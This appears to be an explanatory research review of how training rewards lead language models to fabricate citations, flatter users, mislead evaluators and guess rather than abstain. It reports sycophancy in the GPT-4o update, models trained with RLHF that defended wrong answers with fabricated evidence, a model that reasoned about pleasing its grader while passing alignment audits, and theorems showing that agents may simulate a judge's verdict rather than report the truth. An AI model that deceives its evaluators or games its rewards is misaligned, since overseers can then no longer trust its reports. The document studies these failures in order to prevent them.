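| Checkpoints | Fabrication, bare question | Fabrication, citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, from the original 12 | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
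| Post-trained, from the original 12 | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, from all 15 | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, from all 15 | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The gap between the two changes (the interaction) is 47.8 points on 12 checkpoints and 41.5 on 15. The original three base models mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for citations, so the fall among base models is not a sign of caution. The Qwen base model's fabrication rate instead rose from 48 to 72 per cent, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise among post-trained models is the finding that holds up in both sets of checkpoints.

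Asking for citations might lead to more fake sources only because it makes answers longer. To test this, a third prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated sources in 45.5 per cent of these answers, compared with 73.8 per cent when the prompt asked for citations.

The size of that gap depends on how Naboulsi identified fabrications. In his registered procedure, a program looked up each citation in bibliographic databases, and a language model with web search re-examined only those that the program had failed to confirm. He checked 20 of the confirmed citations by hand and found that 8 were fabricated. He then had the language model re-examine 6,852 confirmed citations. This corrected procedure gives the gap of 28.4 points, and the registered one gives 12.6. Both are well above the 5-point minimum he had set in advance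 for blaming the request for citations.

The corrected procedure also makes mistakes. The 20 citations that Naboulsi checked by hand were part of a sample of 150, which he labelled alone. The language model had classified 60 of the 150 as fabricated, but 12 of those were real. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

### Following instructions as a rival explanation

Post-training teaches models to do what the user asks. If a model complies with a request for two sources but doesn't know two, it will invent at least one, even if no reward ever favoured citations. Naboulsi acknowledges that his study can't rule out this explanation. The prompt for a longer answer doesn't help rule it out, because a model can write three paragraphs without inventing a source.

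Some of his other figures fit this explanation well. Across all 12 checkpoints, asking for citations raised fabrication from 16 to 45 per cent on the known-real questions, from 29 to 51 per cent on the obscure ones, and from 55 to 61 per cent on the unanswerable ones. The increase was largest on the questions with the best-known answers, possibly because a model knew the famous paper and then invented a second to reach the required two.

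The fourth prompt told the models to say so if they weren't certain that a source existed. Fabrication fell to between 8 and 14 per cent on all three types of question. Inability can't be the whole explanation, because the models fabricated much less without knowing any more than before. But they were also following instructions when they held back.

Post-trained models fabricated citations in about a third of their answers when given only the question. This doesn't establish that they habitually cite without being asked, because many of the questions themselves call for particular works. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models from seven providers and found that none produced formal citations unless the prompt asked for them.

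### Which judges pay for more sources

Naboulsi also built a simple judge to test whether a reward that never checks sources would give higher scores to the models that fabricate more. It scores an answer on four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and the venues look. He fitted it to Tülu 3 answers and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the final model. The judge scored the final model's answer higher in 86 per cent of pairs.

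Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers, the judge tied on 856, and its preference for the final model dropped to 52 per cent, counting ties as half. So convincing formatting and plausible names added almost nothing. Naboulsi ran this comparison after finding that his registered control was too loose, and he labels it post hoc.

The experiment shows what a reward that counts sources would select for, but its judge did not learn from human preferences and was not used to train the models. Evidence on real judges is mixed. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes votes from a public website of the same name, where users choose between two anonymous answers from models with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a smaller sample, where the researchers checked whether each cited page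 supported the claim, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with votes (coefficient 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, so users may have been responding to something else about the answers.

Unlike casual users, researchers with access to the sources tended to prefer answers with fewer citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, adjusting for length and content. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. For Skywork, a language model trained to supply rewards, the drop was 12.8 points, even though it couldn't open the sources. Of three general-purpose models used as judges, one slightly preferred fewer citations and the other two showed no clear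 preference. A reward based on casual users' votes might therefore encourage padding with citations, while one based on Skywork's judgements would probably discourage it.

### Changing only the reward

To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of instruction-following, an experiment must change only the reward during training. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same questions with the same settings. The first copy would earn a bonus for each source it cites, the second would earn a bonus for each cited source that exists, and the third copy's reward would not depend on sources. All three would earn the same credit for following other instructions, and each version would need several training runs to average out chance.

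If counting sources causes fabrication, the first copy should invent more sources than the third. If learning to follow instructions is enough to cause it, those two copies should invent sources about equally often when a prompt asks for citations. The second copy would show how much it helps to check that sources exist. A clear result would show whether this kind of reward can produce the behaviour, but not which rewards shaped the models already in use.

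A Stanford course project by Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, tried something close to the second version. Goyal trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using a program that looked up every reference. If an answer has N references, of which V exist and F don't, and k of its S sentences have no citation, its reward is

R = (V − 2F)/N − 0.1 × k/S.

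An answer without references gets a reward of −1. On 40 new questions, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5 to 76.7 per cent, while the number of references per answer hardly changed. The improvement comes from a single training sequence, and no version rewarded quantity alone, so the result can't show that rewarding only the number of references causes fabrication.

The −1 for citing nothing was meant to stop the model from avoiding penalties by leaving out references, but it was too mild for a model this unreliable. If a share p of the references exist and every sentence has a citation, the reward is 3p − 2, which is below −1 whenever p is less than a third. The model's share rose from about 15 per cent to 23 per cent, so it would have received a higher reward by citing nothing. It apparently never learned to do this, perhaps because it seldom produced an answer without references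 for the reward to reinforce.

### Real sources that the agent didn't use

Naboulsi's models, all open-weight and with at most 72 billion parameters, answered from memory. Newer research agents can usually search, which makes it easier to cite sources that exist, but those sources may not support the claim. Neither Naboulsi's checker nor Goyal's reward tested for this, and under Goyal's reward the model sometimes drifted towards citing famous but off-topic papers.

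*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with web search often answer from the snippets on the results page. Their citations were unfaithful 6.4 per cent of the time when they did this, compared with 2.3 per cent when they opened pages and combined what they found. A reward for citing real sources is the same whether or not the model opens the pages.

Rewarding the right answer doesn't guarantee that the agent read its sources. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes search agents rewarded in training for correctly formatted searches and correct final answers. Some learned to run searches whose results had no effect on the answer. The paper proposes giving each retrieved passage an identifier, requiring the agent to state at each step which passages were useful, and checking its final answer against the passages it cites.

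## Rewards based on human approval

Developers can reward human approval of a whole answer, rather than one feature such as its number of citations, by asking raters which of two answers they prefer or by collecting ratings from users. The main risk is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. A sycophantic research agent might tell a user who expects referees to be biased that the red-card data show bias.

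### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI staff had recognised the problem by 27 April. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and the next day they began restoring the previous version.

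GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post gives the weights of the signals or reports a retraining without the thumbs data, so it isn't clear how much that signal contributed.

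Changes that look harmless one at a time can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that agreeing with a mistaken user loses 0.2 points on the primary signal and gains 0.3 on user ratings, and that the total reward is a weighted average of the two. Agreeing then raises the total once user ratings carry more than 40 per cent of the weight. If three changes each shift 15 per cent of the weight to user ratings, correcting the user still gives the higher total after one or two changes. After all three, user ratings carry 45 per cent of the weight, and agreeing gives the higher total.

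OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. The new version generally did well in automated tests of its personality and of skills such as maths and coding. In a small user trial, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although it was researching related problems. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

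The user trial was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up by agreeing with users would do well on these measures, so OpenAI could not tell from a good result whether the model was better or just more flattering. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard.

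OpenAI announced several changes afterwards:

- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process.
- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination and deception, could block a launch even if user metrics looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would go first to volunteers.
- Feedback would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The last change helps only if users eventually find out that they were misled. Someone who takes bad advice about a job may well find out, but a reader who accepts a false research finding may never learn of the mistake, and so may stay satisfied.

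### What raters prefer

Researchers had found the same preference well before the update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants, and that human raters and the models trained to predict their choices often preferred well-written sycophantic answers (recounted in Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences*).

Raters have other preferences that a model can learn to satisfy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2023 studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. In a third study, by Singhal and colleagues, a model was trained to score well with a judge that had learned from Stack Exchange upvotes, and it wrote longer answers of lower quality. Length and confidence are reasonable proxies for knowledge in ordinary writing, since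 people who know a subject tend to have more to say and less need to hedge. But a model can write more and hedge less without knowing more, and a research agent's hedges often contain the most important information, such as that the effect disappears under two of the five models it tried.

A judge can also favor features that its designers never meant to reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes how several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins often. OpenAI had built a reward model, a model that supplies the rewards in training, to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona. This reward model scored outputs that mentioned such creatures higher than similar outputs that didn't. The trained models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which spread the habit further. Stray mentions of goblins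 are easy to notice, but if a reward model similarly favored statistically significant results, the trained agent's reports would look normal.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on approval would lead a model to mislead people when nobody intended it to. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on predicted human judgements.

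One task was reading comprehension. The model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other task was to write a Python program. Both tasks have ground truth, because readers without a time limit had already settled the right answers and each program had an average of 34 tests to pass. Wen and colleagues kept this ground truth for measuring the results and trained on three proxies:

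- For reading, one reward model learned from people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit.
- A second reward model for reading learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.
- For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests.

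The programming proxy imitated a human judge well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

Wen and colleagues then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each reading answer, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

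| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

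Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. After RLHF, the reading model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence and with subtly flawed arguments about cause and effect. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

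Wen and colleagues' evidence is more direct than what Naboulsi could get from released checkpoints, because they chose the reward themselves and compared the same model before and after training. The evaluators' time limits probably raised their error rates, but reviewers with many machine-written manuscripts to read are also short of time.

### Where sycophancy enters training

If raters reward agreement, sycophancy should rise when a model trains on their preferences. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in maths or medicine when the user objects, and the second how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. The third measures how often its advice validates the user, avoids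 direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. The table gives averages over the three families, calculated from the study's results.

| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

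Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3 went from siding with users 82 per cent of the time to 94 per cent during a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In every model family, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning are the main sources of sycophancy, though they acknowledge that these measurements don't prove causation.

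Their results are good evidence that preference training alone is not to blame. They are weaker evidence about approval as a reward, because the three families' preference training used fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers. OpenAI's method has the model write new answers, rates them and reinforces the best, so the model has more chances to find what the judge rates highly. Approval can also influence supervised fine-tuning, because existing models write some of OpenAI's example answers and can pass on a habit of pleasing, as they did with the goblins.

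Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. The base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, whereas every post-trained model did so to some extent. In Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, base models gave up correct answers more often than the finished models. The base-model figures are probably the least reliable in either study, because base models are not trained to hold conversations and Yang and colleagues had to filter out incoherent replies. Both groups found the behaviour in models that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

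Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If a research agent behaves like this, a reviewer who objects to a finding learns little when the agent withdraws it.

### Reasoning about the grader

Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model reasons explicitly about how to please its judge. According to Naboulsi, they used reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 tasks, each with its own scoring, that they had identified as vulnerable to reward hacking. They then tracked several kinds of reasoning about how to get a high score. One of these, "grader sycophancy", appeared in 27 per cent of the model's attempts at these tasks.

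The model's misaligned behaviour spread far beyond the training tasks, but it seemed as well aligned overall as before this training in an automated behavioural audit and many standard alignment tests. The usual tests also failed to detect the problem with the GPT-4o update.

Qi and colleagues deliberately chose environments that reward exploitation, so the 27 per cent figure is not an estimate for models in general use. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can produce reasoning about the grader, and that a model can pass routine audits while reasoning this way.

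### Predictable and unpredictable mistakes

An agent rewarded for human approval gets the most reward by giving the answer the judge will believe. Whether that answer is honest depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose an agent knows the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and earns one point whenever the judge marks its answer correct, but the judge is wrong on a tenth of the questions.

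If the judge's mistakes always fall on a recognisable kind of question, such as those where the user has stated a mistaken opinion, the agent can learn to give the judge's answer on them. An honest agent then earns 0.9 points per question on average, while one that imitates the judge earns 1.0. If the mistakes are random, the true answer has a 90 per cent chance of approval on every question and the false one has a 10 per cent chance, so no policy can beat honesty, which still earns 0.9 on average.

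Most real judges are somewhere in between. On any one question, a dishonest answer has the higher expected reward only if the agent thinks the judge is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, a tenth of the questions might be recognisably hard, with the judge wrong on 55 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest.

| The judge's mistakes | Reward for honesty | Reward for the best policy |
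|---|---|---|
| All the questions in a recognisable tenth | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 55% of a recognisable tenth, 5% of the rest | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| A random 10% of all questions | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The judge is wrong equally often in all three rows, so a judge's error rate alone is a poor guide to whether the reward favours honesty. In the middle row, the best policy is dishonest on a tenth of the questions, but this dishonesty adds so little reward that training might not find the policy.

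Adding more raters removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If eleven raters are each wrong at random on 10 per cent of questions, their majority is wrong on only about 3 in 10,000. In the middle row, a majority of eleven would almost never be wrong on the easier questions, but it would be wrong on 63 per cent of the hard ones, because each rater is more likely to be wrong than right on those. An honest policy would earn 0.937 and the best policy 0.963. The larger panel is more accurate overall, but it increases the advantage of dishonesty from 0.01 to almost 0.03.

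Raters who favour agreement with the user, or long, confident answers, make predictable mistakes that an agent can exploit, since it can usually tell what the user believes and can always make its prose more confident. These raters are therefore worse for honesty than raters who are wrong equally often but whose mistakes are random. Hiding the user's opinion from raters would help, because they can't favour agreement with an opinion they haven't seen.

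### Two theorems about imperfect judges

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They assume that the judge gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches the judge's best guess, and 0 otherwise. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. They call a judge's mistakes learnable if, on some question in training, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the judge will say.

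Their first theorem is that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. It becomes an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the judge would believe. The proof uses a question where the agent's belief differs from the judge's likely verdict. Only the answer that matches the likely verdict has the highest expected reward, so a robustly capable agent gives that answer although it doesn't believe it.

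The earlier example of the engineer with perfect labels illustrates the second theorem. If the judge makes mistakes only outside training, honesty and simulation tie for the highest reward, and a method that doesn't favor one over the other may produce either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example of such a tie. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

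The first theorem is stronger because it proves that dishonesty will happen, while the second proves only that it may. The first needs the extra assumptions that the agent makes a single decision, that its answer affects only its reward, and that the best policy depends on the circumstances. It holds for almost all such settings. Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that each question asks for the value of one variable.

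Research agents don't fit these assumptions well. Many research questions are about what causes what, not the value of one variable. An agent that decides which experiments to run and which files to keep also influences the evidence the judge sees, so its decisions affect more than its reward. The first theorem doesn't cover such an agent, but this isn't reassuring, because an agent that can shape the evidence has more ways to win approval for a false claim. The requirement of perfect capability is a more important limit. No existing model finds the best answer in every situation, so the theorem describes what the reward favours, not how a particular model will behave.

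Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee to show why the quality of the judge matters. The referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time to decide whether a player is offside. After the match, an infallible video review checks each call, and the referee earns a reward for every correct one. His best policy is to follow the linesmen. When they are wrong he is wrong too, but he has honestly reported what he thought most likely. A second referee mistakenly believes that his linesmen are bribed, and overrules a correct report. He is also honest, but his error comes from poor judgement rather than, as with the first referee, poor information.

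The result changes if the referee can predict the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer always thinks close calls should go to the home team, the referee earns the most by giving them to the home team, whatever the linesmen report.

### What the theorems leave possible

A judge avoids this problem, at least on questions where it can see the truth. Friedl and colleagues show that if an agent has enough information and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. Developers can therefore try to let the judge observe more. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. A judge of research can similarly observe more by reading the agent's code and logs.

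Access to the evidence is not always enough. In another of their examples, a drone sends its operator the readings from its laser scanner. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret them, so the drone may have a much better idea of what is in front of it. A reviewer with thousands of lines of logs may be in the same position.

Another option is to examine the model's internal activity, since the impossibility result applies to training methods that depend only on the agent's behaviour. A probe is a simple program that uses this activity to predict a property, such as whether an answer is false. Probes have had mixed success. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs (99.3 per cent on a scale where chance is 50). It did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through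 ordinary RLHF. In Naboulsi's tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on examples of fabricated citations recognised fabrication on new questions, but a probe for general truthfulness did not. If this pattern holds more widely, developers would need verified examples of each kind of dishonesty before they could detect it.

The second theorem also leaves open how often training produces the honest agent. No method of this kind can guarantee one, but honest agents could still be the usual result. Experiments that distinguish the two policies after training could help settle this. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by giving a model contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model says whatever it thinks the grader rewards, its answers should change when that belief changes, while an honest model's answers should stay the same.

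Friedl and colleagues also point out a difference between their problem and mechanism design. An auctioneer rewards honesty immediately by handing over the painting, whereas developers usually want a model to stay honest after training, when its answers no longer earn rewards. This limits what any reward scheme can achieve, including those that score agents without a trusted judge. Even if honesty earns the most under the scheme, developers must either keep rewarding the agent while it works or find out whether it stays honest without rewards.

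## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

If the judge has an answer key, an agent can't win approval for a wrong answer by flattering the judge or sounding sure. But the usual grading still rewards guessing, because it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame such grading for the persistence of hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the same case in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

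### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

In one example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Under right-or-wrong grading, a random date still has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance.

Suppose wrong answers carry no penalty, and an agent knows that at least one of a finite set of plausible answers is right, but not which. The probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score and abstaining scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the agent is. If a question might have no right answer, as with Naboulsi's questions about works that don't exist, guessing still has a higher expected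 score than abstaining unless the agent is certain that no right answer exists.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent formed its beliefs, so it also covers agents that search. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured the effect by training a model with 7 billion parameters using Search-R1, which rewards search agents for matching the answer key. All the training questions had answers. The researchers tested the model on new questions after deleting the evidence it needed. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47 per cent to between 3 and 14 per cent, depending on the run. Most of the extra answers were probably guesses, since the evidence was gone.

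Rewards aren't the only cause of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also show that a base model makes errors before anyone rewards it, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, adds that hallucinations are avoidable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Whether it learns to abstain depends on what later training and testing reward.

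Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user meaningfully gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so inventing an answer can score higher than admitting ignorance.

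### How large the penalty should be

Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention earn a, and a wrong answer lose L. If the agent's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)L. This is higher than a when

p > (a + L)/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Right-or-wrong grading sets both a and L to zero, so the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If abstaining earns nothing, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which doesn't fit its formula, since a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two-thirds.

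Credit for abstaining can have the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer also set the confidence threshold for answering at 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each reward and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3, and neither step changes which choice has the highest expected reward.

Suppose a calibrated research agent has drafted 100 claims. It is 95 per cent confident in each of 60 claims and 30 per cent confident in each of the other 40.

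| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State all 100 claims | 69 | 31 | 69 | −24 |
| State only the 60 strong claims | 57 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

Without a penalty, the 40 weak claims add 12 points, and nearly a third of the report's claims are false. With the penalty, they lower the score by 72 points, so the agent does better to leave them out. This works only if the agent knows which claims are weak. If it wrongly believed that each of the 40 was 80 per cent likely to be true, it would state them and score −24 overall.

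The judge also has to catch the errors. Kalai and colleagues note that many benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers. If a judge catches only half of the wrong answers and gives the others full marks, a nominal penalty of 3 becomes an average loss of 1, and the threshold for answering drops from 0.75 to 0.5. If it catches only a quarter, wrong answers score zero on average, the same as abstaining, so guessing is always worthwhile again.

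Kalai and colleagues propose explicit confidence targets, with the threshold and the penalty for wrong answers stated in each question's instructions. Some exams have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. When the penalty is unstated, a model that answers more often does best under some penalties and one that abstains more often does best under others, so no single model is best under all of them. When it is stated, one model could be best at every threshold by answering when its confidence exceeds the target and abstaining otherwise. The paper calls this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across several thresholds.

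### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The simplest way to apply a penalty is to state it in the prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this on 11 leading models with school maths, medical exam questions and GPQA. The prompts said that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. As the penalty rises from 1 to 100, the confidence needed for answering to be worthwhile rises from 50 to 99 per cent, so abstentions should become much more common. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10 per cent of the time, and their behaviour hardly changed with the size of the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10 per cent wrong loses about 9 points per question on average, compared with a score of 0 for always abstaining.

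Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewarded giving any answer over abstaining. Overconfidence could also explain the result, because a model that is 99.9 per cent confident in its answer has no reason to abstain. Prompts do sometimes work. Naboulsi's models fabricated less when plainly instructed to admit uncertainty, though following that instruction didn't require them to calculate points. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may respond differently.

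### Putting the penalty into training

Mohamadi and colleagues then changed the reward itself. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on puzzles set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out which of five to seven inhabitants were knights. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the training run.

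Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 per cent of the hard ones, and its error rate fell to 2 or 3 per cent. It also solved fewer puzzles, 77.5 per cent compared with about 84 per cent. When it answered, it was right about 95 per cent of the time with a penalty of 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time with a penalty of 10.

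The model with a penalty of 1 was still too cautious. When the researchers repeated each puzzle until it gave an answer, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5 per cent and got about 7 per cent wrong. Per 100 puzzles, that is about 15 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, a net gain at a penalty of 1. However, with this method readers see an ordinary answer and don't learn that the agent declined several times before giving it.

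No model was best under every penalty. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The model trained with a penalty of 5 averaged 0.66 and 0.55 under the same two conditions. Mohamadi and colleagues take this to mean there is no universally best model. But their training prompts required "sufficient confidence" without stating the penalty, so each model could learn only one threshold. Training a single model on many stated penalties would be a fairer test of Kalai and colleagues' prediction.

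In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining, *a*. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (*a* + 1)/2. They trained two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know".

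| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

The formula predicts the results in the top row. A blind guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so at that threshold abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing. As the reward for abstaining rises, both models abstain more, but Granite goes from almost never abstaining to always abstaining within a narrow range of rewards.

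A rise in abstentions is useful only if the model declines the right questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) measures this by abstention precision, the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong. If a model abstains at random, its precision equals its overall error rate. By a rough calculation from the results before and after training, Qwen's precision was 53 per cent at an abstention reward of 0.3, well above its original error rate of 33 per cent. Granite's was about 60 per cent at a reward of 0, not much above its error rate of 53 per cent. The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by 10 points.

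On open-ended maths problems, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03 per cent of its answers before training, although the prompt offered the option. Training sampled eight answers per question, so only about one question in 400 would have produced an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this by first fine-tuning the model on examples with a random 30 per cent of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39 per cent of the maths problems, got 35 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. The model that never abstained got 66 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong, and it was more accurate even when compared only with the other model's results on the problems it answered. If a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned nothing,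 the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be almost 4 points before the abstaining model scored higher. Random replacement seems to have taught the model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to. Another version, which learned to abstain on the questions it had originally got wrong, did worse still, with 21 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong.

### Search agents that can decline

The best evidence on research agents comes from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), who trained a 7-billion-parameter model in *To Answer or to Abstain* to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and abstaining earned a reward between the two. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering equals the reward for abstaining.

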